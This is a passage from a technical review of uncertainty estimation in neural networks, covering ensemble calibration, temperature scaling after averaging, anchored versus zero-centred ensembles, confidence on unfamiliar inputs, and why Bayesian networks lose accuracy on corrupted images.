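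If the two members had a confidence of 0.95 with the same 80% accuracy, each would have an ECE of 0.15. Where they agree, their ensemble would have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 94%, and its overall ECE would be below 0.01. The members are more accurate where they agree, but averaging leaves their confidence there unchanged, so it lowers the ECE of these overconfident members and raises that of the calibrated ones. Both effects are weaker in real networks, which share many of their mistakes.

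ECE cannot tell the two kinds of error apart, because it takes the absolute gap in each bin. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, drop the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big).$$

The sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a positive value means underconfidence. It is +0.10 for the ensemble of calibrated members and −0.15 for each overconfident member. Overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others, so Seligmann and colleagues also report the ordinary ECE.

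### Fitting the temperature after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery tested the effect on CIFAR-100 with ResNets trained on all 50,000 images. They scored the networks as trained and averaged their predictions. They then fitted a temperature to each network on validation data and averaged again. Finally, they averaged the uncalibrated networks' predictions and fitted one temperature to the result. ECE is in percent.

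| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble first, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members improved the ECE and NLL of every member but worsened both for the ensemble. The first two rows show the usual experiment, in which the members start out overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery think ensembling got its reputation for calibration from such experiments.

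An averaged prediction has no raw scores to divide by the temperature, so the procedure divides the logarithms of the averaged probabilities instead, then rescales the results into probabilities. In the two-member example, a temperature of ½ squares the odds. Odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, which equals the accuracy where the members agree. Even odds stay even. One temperature therefore calibrates this ensemble perfectly, but a single temperature may not be enough for real ensembles.

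Alternatively, all members can share one temperature, chosen to give their averaged prediction the best score. This deliberately makes the individual members slightly overconfident. It worked about as well as fitting a temperature after averaging, which is a little simpler to implement. Taking the median of the members' probabilities or discarding outliers before averaging gave no consistent improvement.

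Most of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments used very little data, for example 950 training and 50 validation images from CIFAR-10, with 30 networks per ensemble. They trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to leave networks underconfident. Plain averaging then improved NLL and the Brier score but seriously worsened ECE. Fitting a temperature after averaging kept these gains without worsening ECE. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so the averaged predictions needed sharpening. They suspect that a similar mechanism explains the reported benefit of cold posteriors. Fitting the temperature on the training images did not work, so the method needs held-out data, though a few dozen examples can be enough.

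### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Ashukha and colleagues want log-likelihoods compared only after each method's temperature has been optimized. The two-member example shows why. The ensemble of calibrated members and the ensemble of overconfident members choose the same classes on the same images, but their raw NLLs are 0.43 and 0.37, which makes the second look clearly better. After temperature fitting both score 0.37, so the raw difference came only from how sharp the members' predictions were.

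Adjusting the temperature can also change a comparison on real data. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues gave a deep ensemble of 50-layer ResNets test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of each test image. This worsened the ensemble's raw log-likelihood but improved its log-likelihood at the best temperature. Many reported advantages of Bayesian methods over ordinary networks also shrank after temperature adjustment.

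Fitting the temperature requires held-out data, but the CIFAR sets have only a training and a test part. Holding out training images weakens the networks, so they can't be compared with networks trained on the full training set. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, swap the halves, and repeat this five times. They found no similar fix for calibration error. A refined version of the measure, which uses bins of equal size and looks at every class, still ranked methods differently depending on the number of bins and on a cut-off for small probabilities.

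### What the anchored penalty does to confidence and accuracy

Pearce and colleagues compared unregularised, zero-centred and anchored ensembles of five networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and on film reviews from IMDb. They recorded accuracy and the share of predictions made with at least 90% confidence. The figures are averages over five runs, and the shares in the table are for the training data.

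| Ensemble | Fashion MNIST, accuracy | Fashion MNIST, confident share | IMDb, accuracy | IMDb, confident share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | 89.0% | 73% | 89.1% | 67% |
| Zero-centred | 87.8% | 63% | 87.1% | 61% |
| Anchored | 88.0% | 63% | 87.7% | 60% |

Anchoring lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point on Fashion MNIST and 1.4 on IMDb, compared with no penalty. The zero-centred ensemble lost slightly more accuracy and its predictions became just as cautious, so the loss comes from the penalty itself, not from where it is centred. The loss also depends on the prior, because a wider prior weakens the penalty. A single network with weight decay was less accurate than any of the ensembles, at 86.8% on Fashion MNIST and 85.3% on IMDb.

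The anchored ensemble's lower confidence is weak evidence about its calibration. On Fashion MNIST, which has ten classes, 63% of its predictions have confidence above 0.9, so its average confidence could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%. Its accuracy of 88% falls inside that range, so it could be overconfident or underconfident. If the unregularised ensemble was already well calibrated, lowering the confidence made calibration worse.

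A fair test would train all three ensembles with the same architecture, data, augmentation, optimiser, number of members and tuning budget. It would then fit one temperature per ensemble after averaging, using the same held-out images, and report accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE on ordinary and corrupted test data over several seeds. Fitting the temperature is especially important because a penalty that lowers confidence everywhere has roughly the same effect as a higher temperature. Any advantage that remains after the fitting must come from the ensemble lowering its confidence on the inputs it is more likely to misclassify.

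The closest experiments leave open how anchoring affects a classifier's calibration. Pearce and colleagues compared unregularised, regularised and anchored ensembles, but for classifiers they measured only accuracy and the share of predictions made with high confidence. Delaunoy and Louppe measured how closely an anchored ensemble approximated the Bayesian posterior, but did not include an ordinary deep ensemble. Ashukha and colleagues and Rahaman and Thiery fitted temperatures carefully but included no anchored ensemble.

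### Calibration as images get worse

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) is the standard study of deep ensembles on shifted data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, covering 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. They compared a single network, the same network with a temperature fitted on ordinary validation images, an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout and several variational methods. On CIFAR-10 they tuned every method for validation log-likelihood.

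The table gives the ECE across the 80 corrupted versions. A quarter of the versions have an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter have an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, with temperature | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
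| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, single network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, with temperature | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| ImageNet, deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew. On the least corrupted images the deep ensemble was no better calibrated than dropout, and on CIFAR-10 it was slightly worse than a single network with a fitted temperature. Mild underconfidence from averaging would explain that, although ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. On heavily corrupted images the ensemble was much better calibrated. Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every image, and the value that suits clear images is too low for blurred ones. Averaging lowers confidence more on images where the members disagree more.

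Ovadia and colleagues did not fit a temperature for the ensemble, so their comparison leaves out the version that Rahaman and Thiery recommend. Rahaman and Thiery later ran a small test of that version on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, using networks trained on 1,000 images with mixup. The ECE was 6.6% for the single networks, 15.1% for the plain ensemble, and 1.7% for the ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging. The plain ensemble was worse than its members even on shifted data because mixup had already made those members underconfident. An ensemble's calibration under shift therefore depends on how its members were trained, but a test with one kind of noise and very small training sets is too narrow to show whether plain ensembles are usually better or worse calibrated than their members.

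In the 2019 study, other methods outperformed deep ensembles on some tests. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, variational inference degraded the least. Ovadia and colleagues also tested click prediction on 37 million online advertisements, simulating shift by randomly replacing the categories that describe each advertisement. The ensemble's median NLL was far better than the single network's (0.552 against 0.788), but its median ECE was no better (0.100 against 0.097). Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categories were random. Fitting a temperature on ordinary data made the single network worse on all three scores.

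### Whether one larger network does as well

Ten networks have ten times the parameters of one, so some of the ensemble's advantage might come from size. Ovadia and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by doubling the number of filters in the single network. The wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong corruption.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues asked whether an ensemble does better on shifted data than a single network that is equally good on ordinary data. They collected 137 single networks for CIFAR-10, covering 32 architectures, and 78 for ImageNet, and built ensembles of four networks. For each model they plotted its score on ordinary images against its score on a shifted set, such as new photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure. Single networks that do better on ordinary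 images also tend to do better on shifted ones, and their points fall close to a line.

Ensembles did about as well on shifted data as single networks with the same error on ordinary data, whereas they should have done better if the variety among their members made them robust. Lines relating the two errors, fitted separately to single networks and ensembles, had coefficients that differed by at most 1%. The relationship was less linear for NLL and the Brier score, but ensembles and single networks still overlapped. ECE could not be tested this way, because a single network's ECE on ordinary data hardly predicts its ECE on shifted data. A squared version of calibration error is predictable in this way, and ensembles had no advantage on it either.

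An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had the same Brier scores as a single, much wider network, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. The two also tended to improve on the same images. The correlation between their per-image gains over a single ResNet-18 was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer set.

Abe and colleagues also examined the disagreement itself. Let $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ be a measure of uncertainty, which is zero when one class has all the probability. Then

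$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \lVert p_m - \bar p\rVert^2.$$

For the cat and dog example, each member has $U = 0.32$, the disagreement is 0.18, and the ensemble has $U = 0.5$. Disagreement and the members' own uncertainty are both higher on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for both kinds of data, although people had taken its increase on shifted images as a sign that it detects shift. In the researchers' check of exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, the posterior variance stayed higher on shifted data even after a similar correction. They conclude that members are biased substitutes for posterior samples, and that disagreement alone is an unsafe measure of model uncertainty.

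This challenge is compatible with the control by Ovadia and colleagues. Doubling the filters of a small network need not make it match an ensemble of ten networks on ordinary data, and if it falls short there, it should also fall short on shifted data. Abe and colleagues accept that a single network that matches an ensemble can be hard to train, and they still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a model. They claim that the improvement is the same kind that a better single network provides.

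The claim has two limits. First, all the scores evaluate one input at a time, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues had found that ensembles gain most when several predictions are scored jointly. The single network in their comparison was not a larger one matched for accuracy, so the two studies don't show whether the gain would remain after such a match. Second, the plots include no anchored ensembles. Anchoring changes what members predict when the data leave weights undetermined, and the line fitted to ordinary networks gives no evidence about this effect.

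### Ensembles whose members hardly differ

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) supports the view that averaging can help only if ensemble members disagree. Besides the small MNIST study described earlier, it compared BatchEnsemble, whose members share nearly all their weights, with a deep ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on images at the strongest level of corruption. The comparison followed the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues, using ResNet-18 networks and five random seeds.

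| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

The deep ensemble was the best calibrated in both settings, and dropout matched its accuracy on corrupted images. But the deep ensemble was still poorly calibrated, since its ECE of 0.206 means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. BatchEnsemble stayed close to the single network throughout. The disagreement among its members, measured as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, was 0.008 on corrupted images, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported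 much better results with wider networks and three to five times as many epochs, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale.

Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion on tabular and time series data, where BatchEnsemble roughly matched deep ensembles. For regression on California house prices, they made a shifted test set by excluding extreme values of two features from training. On this set, both kinds of ensemble had an RMSE of about 0.18, while a single network's rose to about 0.54. The deep ensemble's members disagreed much more than BatchEnsemble's, with a model variance of 0.386 against 0.073, and its NLL was slightly better. On the ordinary test set, every method overestimated its uncertainty, which is the regression counterpart of an underconfident classifier.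 The single network was the best calibrated there because it had no disagreement between members to add to an estimate that was already too wide.

Fully independent training does not guarantee variety either. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five graph networks, which work on data made of linked nodes and update each node from its neighbours. Their main benchmark had three classification tasks, on a network of scientific papers, a network of crowd workers, and molecules screened for activity against HIV.

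| Data set | NLL, single | NLL, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer (papers) | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Tolokers2 (workers) | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| MolHIV (molecules) | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.057 | 0.054 |

The ensembles gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than single networks did, compared with roughly 20% more in the well-known image experiments. Ensembles of ten networks did no better than ensembles of five, and the gain on shifted versions of two data sets was below 3%. Averaging the weights of an ensemble's networks into one network usually gave a worse model, which shows that the weights differed. However, the networks computed nearly the same function.

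Vieira and colleagues trace this to smoothing. Updating nodes from their neighbours makes the predictions of linked nodes similar, and training fixes the predictions at the labelled nodes, so there is little room left for members to differ in between. For networks that fit the labelled nodes exactly, they prove that the members' total variance over all nodes obeys

$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

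Here the energy of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences across links, $\rho$ is a limit on the members' average energy, and $E_{\min}$ is the lowest energy of any set of predictions that fits the labels. $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. For example, if three nodes are in a row and the end nodes have labels 0 and 1, the smoothest prediction for the middle node is 0.5, with energy $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, and $\lambda = 2$. If the members' energy averages at most 0.6, their variance at the middle node cannot exceed 0.05. The bound applies to predictions for nodes, so it does not explain the result on molecules, where the network classifies a whole graph. It also assumes that trained networks make smooth predictions.

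Plain ensembles have also struggled with fine-tuning. Seligmann and colleagues tested Bayesian methods on data with natural shifts, such as satellite images and product reviews, mostly by fine-tuning pre-trained networks. Ensembling usually improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin, but it failed with large language models for text classification, where variational inference on the last layer was much more accurate. Members that all start from one pre-trained model probably stay too close together, as the work on basins suggests.

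### Giving each member its own uncertainty

A deep ensemble keeps one weight setting per basin, so it might improve if its members also described the uncertainty around their own solutions. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of architecture and data, covering images, film reviews and molecules, and used weight decay, so their plain ensembles are zero-centred. To each network they added a distribution over its weights in one of three ways, including SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited in further training, and a Gaussian over the last layer only. They built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members from the networks with and without these distributions.

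The table gives average log-likelihood ranks among five methods, where 1 is best. It leaves out one of the five, a variant of the last-layer method.

| Members | Plain networks | Averaged weights, no distribution | SWAG | Last-layer Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The plain network ranked worst alone but best in ensembles of ten or more, and the ECE ranking changed in the same way. Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Drawing more samples from each member did not help, and member weights fitted on validation data came out almost exactly equal.

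One explanation they offer, which Rahaman and Thiery's experiment would also suggest, is that they had tuned each Bayesian network separately for validation log-likelihood. This improves each network's own calibration but can leave the average underconfident. Shrinking all the members' distributions by a common factor improved the ensembles in nearly every case they tried on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, moderate shrinking made them better than the plain ensembles of five and ten members. Crude approximations and badly chosen priors are other possible causes.

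The rankings use raw log-likelihood, so a temperature fitted after averaging might narrow the differences. The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs but made worse predictions on ordinary ones. Anchored ensembles may face the same tradeoff. Pearce and colleagues chose their priors to describe plausible weights, and a prior that suits each member can still make the averaged prediction underconfident.

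## Unfamiliar inputs and the effect of unused weights

An unfamiliar input can activate weights that had no effect during training. These unused weights end at zero in a zero-centred ensemble, at random anchors in an anchored ensemble and at their starting values in an unregularised one. Anchoring should therefore make the most difference on unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues found that anchored ensembles made far fewer confident predictions on images from outside the training classes. A 2021 study of nearly exact Bayesian networks, whose unused weights are also random, found that this randomness can badly damage accuracy when images are corrupted but still belong to the training classes.

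### Confidence on images from outside the training classes

Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on eight of the ten Fashion MNIST classes, leaving out sneakers and trousers. Each network had three hidden layers of 100 units and trained on 48,000 images for 30 epochs. The researchers then counted how often each ensemble gave some class a probability of at least 90%. The table shows these percentages, averaged over five runs.

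| Input | Unregularised | Zero-centred | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 73.3 | 63.4 | 63.1 |
| Sneakers (unseen class) | 78.1 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Trousers (unseen class) | 38.0 | 26.9 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 30.1 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MNIST digits | 10.4 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Rotated clothes | 57.1 | 55.6 | 49.7 |
| Flipped clothes | 30.0 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Clothes with inverted brightness | 22.2 | 21.3 | 2.5 |
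| Gaussian noise | 4.2 | 11.2 | 0.6 |
| A few very bright pixels | 4.8 | 17.4 | 0.6 |

The anchored ensemble was less confident than the unregularised one in every row, including on the training images. Part of its lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore applies to all inputs, and a higher temperature would also produce it. The zero-centred ensemble is a better comparison because it was as confident as the anchored one on the training images. The anchored ensemble's share of confident predictions was about half the zero-centred ensemble's on digits and photographs, and many times smaller on noise and inverted images.

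Averaging several networks also made confident predictions less common. A single network with weight decay was confident on 16.0% of the digits and 27.1% of the noise images, compared with 7.2% and 11.2% for an ensemble of five such networks.

Anchoring did not help with the unseen classes. On trousers, the zero-centred ensemble was confident less often than the anchored one (26.9% against 32.5%), but the standard errors are 2.0 and 3.7 points, so the difference could be chance. On sneakers the two tied, and both were confident nearly as often as on the training images. Sneakers look much like the sandals and ankle boots in the training set and light up the same pixels, so few unused weights affect the predictions.

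The film review networks gave similar results. They learned to label IMDb reviews as positive or negative, and Pearce and colleagues then tested them on news stories and meaningless strings of words. The shares are again in percent.

| Input | Unregularised | Zero-centred | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reviews | 67.0 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Reuters news stories | 10.2 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| One word repeated | 14.1 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
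| Random words | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Random words from the 100 rarest | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |

Anchoring made a large difference only for the rarest words. The network stores a list of weights for each word, and training barely changes the lists for rare words. Those weights are close to unused, which probably explains the result.

On CIFAR-10, Pearce and colleagues left out ships and dogs and trained networks of about nine million weights on the other eight classes. A single network with weight decay was confident on 54% of MNIST digits. The ensembles followed the same pattern as in the other two experiments, and the gap between them widened as the inputs became less like the training images. Anchored members trained for 25 epochs, zero-centred members for 30 and unregularised members for 15, so that their accuracy and training confidence would roughly match. This makes their confidence on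 unfamiliar inputs easier to compare, but stopping early also regularises a network, so the CIFAR-10 result reflects both the penalty and the training time.

The unregularised ensemble is also not the full 2017 recipe for a deep ensemble, because it leaves out the adversarial examples.

### What a ranking measure would add

The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and a method can look better at that threshold without being better at telling unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones. For example, doubling the temperature of a single network that sorts reviews into two classes lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.81, and only reviews that used to get at least 0.988 still count as confident. The confident share falls on every kind of input, but the order of the inputs from most to least certain does not change. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays the same.

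Suppose a system flags every input with confidence below 90% as unfamiliar. With the anchored ensemble, it flags 95.9% of the MNIST digits but also 36.9% of the training images. With the unregularised ensemble, it flags 89.6% of the digits and 26.7% of the training images. For four kinds of input, the table gives the percentage flagged minus the percentage of training images flagged, in percentage points, where higher is better.

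| Unfamiliar input | Unregularised | Zero-centred | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 62.9 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 43.2 | 51.9 | 56.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 69.1 | 52.2 | 62.5 |
| Trousers | 35.3 | 36.5 | 30.6 |

By this measure the unregularised ensemble is best on digits and noise, although the anchored ensemble had the lowest share of confident predictions on both. The order is different for average entropy, which is higher on digits than on training images by 0.95 for the anchored ensemble, 0.81 for the zero-centred one and 0.79 for the unregularised one. Both measures use the training images as the ordinary inputs, which makes every method look better, since networks are usually less certain about new images than about those they were trained on. AUROC on held-out images would compare the ensembles at all thresholds, but Pearce and colleagues do not report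 it.

Jordahn and colleagues used AUROC to compare plain ensembles with ensembles whose members each had a distribution over their weights. The best method depended on the data set and the architecture, so more randomness in the weights does not reliably improve AUROC. On molecular data, the ensemble with SWAG distributions beat the plain one, but an ensemble that averaged each member's weights from late in training, without using a distribution, did better still.

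### A pixel that is always black

Some corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image. Let a hidden unit receive such a pixel, with value $x$, through a weight $w$, and let the rest of the picture contribute 1. The unit outputs

$$h = \max(0,\, 1 + wx).$$

During training $x = 0$, so $w$ does not affect the output. The gradient of the training error with respect to $w$ is proportional to $x$, so it is also zero, and only a penalty can change $w$.

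Suppose the network distinguishes boots from bags. It turns the unit's output $h$ into a score of $4h - 2$, and the score into a probability for "boot" of $1/(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$. While the pixel is black, $h = 1$, so every member of every ensemble gives "boot" a probability of 0.88. Now suppose three members have starting weights of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and anchors of −1.2, 0.2 and 1.0, and the pixel lights up.

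| Ensemble | Trained $w$ | "Boot" at $x = 1$, by member | Average | "Boot" at $x = 3$, by member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised | −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.69, 0.92, 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.17, 0.96, 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Zero-centred | 0, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Anchored | −1.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.12, 0.94, 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.12, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.70 |

If the picture is noise that happens to resemble a boot, a probability of 0.88 is far too high, and the anchored ensemble gives the better answer. If it is a boot photographed with a faulty pixel, the zero-centred ensemble correctly ignores the pixel, while one anchored member misclassifies the boot as a bag. The anchored ensemble responds the same way to both pictures because the training data contain no evidence about whether a lit pixel in that corner matters.

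The unregularised ensemble comes close to the anchored one when the pixel is bright enough for the ensemble's small starting weights to matter. This fits the Fashion MNIST results. One kind of image had noise pixels with a standard deviation of 2, and another had a few bright pixels with a value of 50, far outside the usual range. The zero-centred ensemble was the most confident on both. Inverting an image makes its black background bright, and on inverted images the anchored ensemble was confident 2.5% of the time, against 21.3% for the zero-centred one.

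In a linear model, random values with mean 0 on unused weights would not change the average prediction. For example, a weight with mean 0 and variance 1 on a pixel of value 3 adds 9 to the prediction's variance and nothing to its mean. A neural network is nonlinear because it clips negative inputs at its hidden units and squashes scores into probabilities, so the ensemble members' errors may not cancel.

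### Accuracy on corrupted images

In the long Monte Carlo runs described earlier, a nearly exact posterior did worse than a deep ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. At the strongest level of pixelation, which replaces small areas with blocks of one colour, the Bayesian average of 20-layer ResNets classified 44% of images correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network. On clean images, however, the Bayesian average was more than five points ahead. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to unused weights.

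Izmailov and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Their Bayesian networks used 90 samples from one run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They compared these with a single MAP estimate and an ensemble of ten MAP estimates. They call this ensemble a deep ensemble, but its members train with weight decay, so it is a zero-centred ensemble. The table gives test accuracy in percent on ordinary and corrupted digits for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

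| Digits | Single MAP estimate | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripes | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

The method closest to the exact posterior lost the most accuracy on noise and brightness. Taking 1,200 samples instead of 100 raised its accuracy on the brightness corruption only from 22.3% to 23.4%. With a small convolutional network, a Bayesian version with a heavier-tailed prior did no better than guessing on bright and foggy digits, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographed house numbers, the Bayesian versions of this network were nearly 20 points less accurate than both the ensemble and the single network.

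On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks beat the ensemble on clean images but did worse than even a single network on most types of corruption, including every kind of noise.

The black pixel is a special case of a general result. Izmailov and colleagues prove that whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training images, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights keeps its prior distribution, while the MAP estimate sets it to zero. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the data might fix the sum of their weights at 2, but they do not constrain the difference between the weights.

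| Training method | Weights | Both pixels at 1 | First pixel only | Second pixel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchors at 1.0 and −1.2 | 2.1, −0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | −0.1 |

The two networks give identical outputs on the training images, but their outputs differ once a corruption such as random noise makes the pixels unequal. Convolutional layers are vulnerable for the same reason if the small patches under a filter don't vary in every direction during training, even though the filters slide over the image and no weight belongs to a single pixel. Shifting a digit sideways changes these patches very little, and the Bayesian networks performed well on shifted digits.

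Izmailov and colleagues show that if pixels light up strongly enough, the class a sampled network picks no longer depends on the rest of the image. The disturbance also adds up over many pixels. Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training, their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1 (the value used for MNIST), and noise with a standard deviation of 3 lights them up. The input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with standard deviation $0.1 \times 3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$. If the weights were zero, the input wouldn't change.

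The same mechanism hurts when there is too little training data to determine the weights. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network scored 53.4% and the single MAP estimate scored 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they scored about the same, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

Weight decay does not always give the best results. In one test, Izmailov and colleagues changed ten pixels in each training image to reveal the label, then removed this hint at test time. Among convolutional networks, the Bayesian network scored 64.3%, the single network 48.6% and the zero-centred ensemble 73.0%. Among fully connected networks, the Bayesian network did best, with 90.8% against 88.7% for each of the others. The harmful weights in this test are ones that the training data determined, but misleadingly.

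### Priors that follow the training images

Izmailov and colleagues kept the Bayesian average and changed the prior. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, after subtracting the mean. Their EmpCov prior for the first-layer weights is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

with a scale $\alpha$ and a very small constant $\epsilon$. The prior variance of the weights in any direction is $\alpha$ times the variance of the data in that direction, plus $\epsilon$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a pixel whose brightness has variance 0.25 gets a weight with a prior standard deviation of 0.5, and an always-black pixel gets one of 0.01. The weight on the black pixel is still random, but too small to do damage. The prior uses the training images and ignores their labels.

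For the convolutional network on MNIST, the EmpCov prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. It helped little with brightness and fog, which shift the average value of the whole image. If a filter's weights sum to 0.6 and the image brightens by 1.44 units, every output of the filter rises by 0.86. If they sum to −0.6, every output falls by the same amount, which can switch a ReLU unit off everywhere. A second prior that favours filters whose weights sum to zero largely fixed the problem for those two corruptions. Neither prior solved the whole problem, and on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average with EmpCov still trailed a single network.

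Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, accept the explanation but point out that EmpCov only brings Bayesian networks level with deep ensembles. They also note that a much older prior, Zellner's g-prior, does the opposite, enlarging the weights in directions where the data vary little. That would suit problems where an informative measurement has a small scale. Shrinking those weights instead assumes that low-variance directions are uninformative, which is probably true of images but need not hold elsewhere.

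Their own remedy, ShiftMatch, keeps the prior unchanged and corrects the test images. It transforms the features of a batch of corrupted images at each layer so that their means and spatial covariances match those of the training set. For a single feature with a training mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2, and a test batch with a mean of 3 and standard deviation of 4, a value of 7 becomes $(7 - 3)/4 \times 2 + 1 = 3$. An always-black pixel had no variance in training, so the method resets it to black and its random weight no longer affects the output. At the strongest corruption of CIFAR-10, ShiftMatch improved Bayesian networks by 24.6% and deep ensembles by 12.4%, and the Bayesian networks then outperformed the ensembles. ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with the same corruption, which the other methods do not, so the comparison with deep ensembles is not like-for-like.

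EmpCov can also serve as the penalty in an ordinary ensemble. *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) reports that this made ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 slightly more accurate on corrupted images and slightly less accurate on clean ones. The gain should be small, because ordinary weight decay already shrinks weights in low-variance directions towards zero.

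Other responses keep the random weights out of the affected directions or train the network to expect a shift. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) makes the hidden units random instead of the weights, which acts like corrupting the input. Of two such models compared, the one with more randomness was more robust to the corruptions imitated by the other. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) starts from the same weakness as the 2021 study. A feature that hardly varies in training is almost indistinguishable from a constant, so the posterior allows it both large and small coefficients. The paper's method trains on small resampled data sets that imitate shifts. It improved accuracy and calibration over existing methods and gave more uncertain predictions far from the data.

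### Whether anchored ensembles have the same weakness

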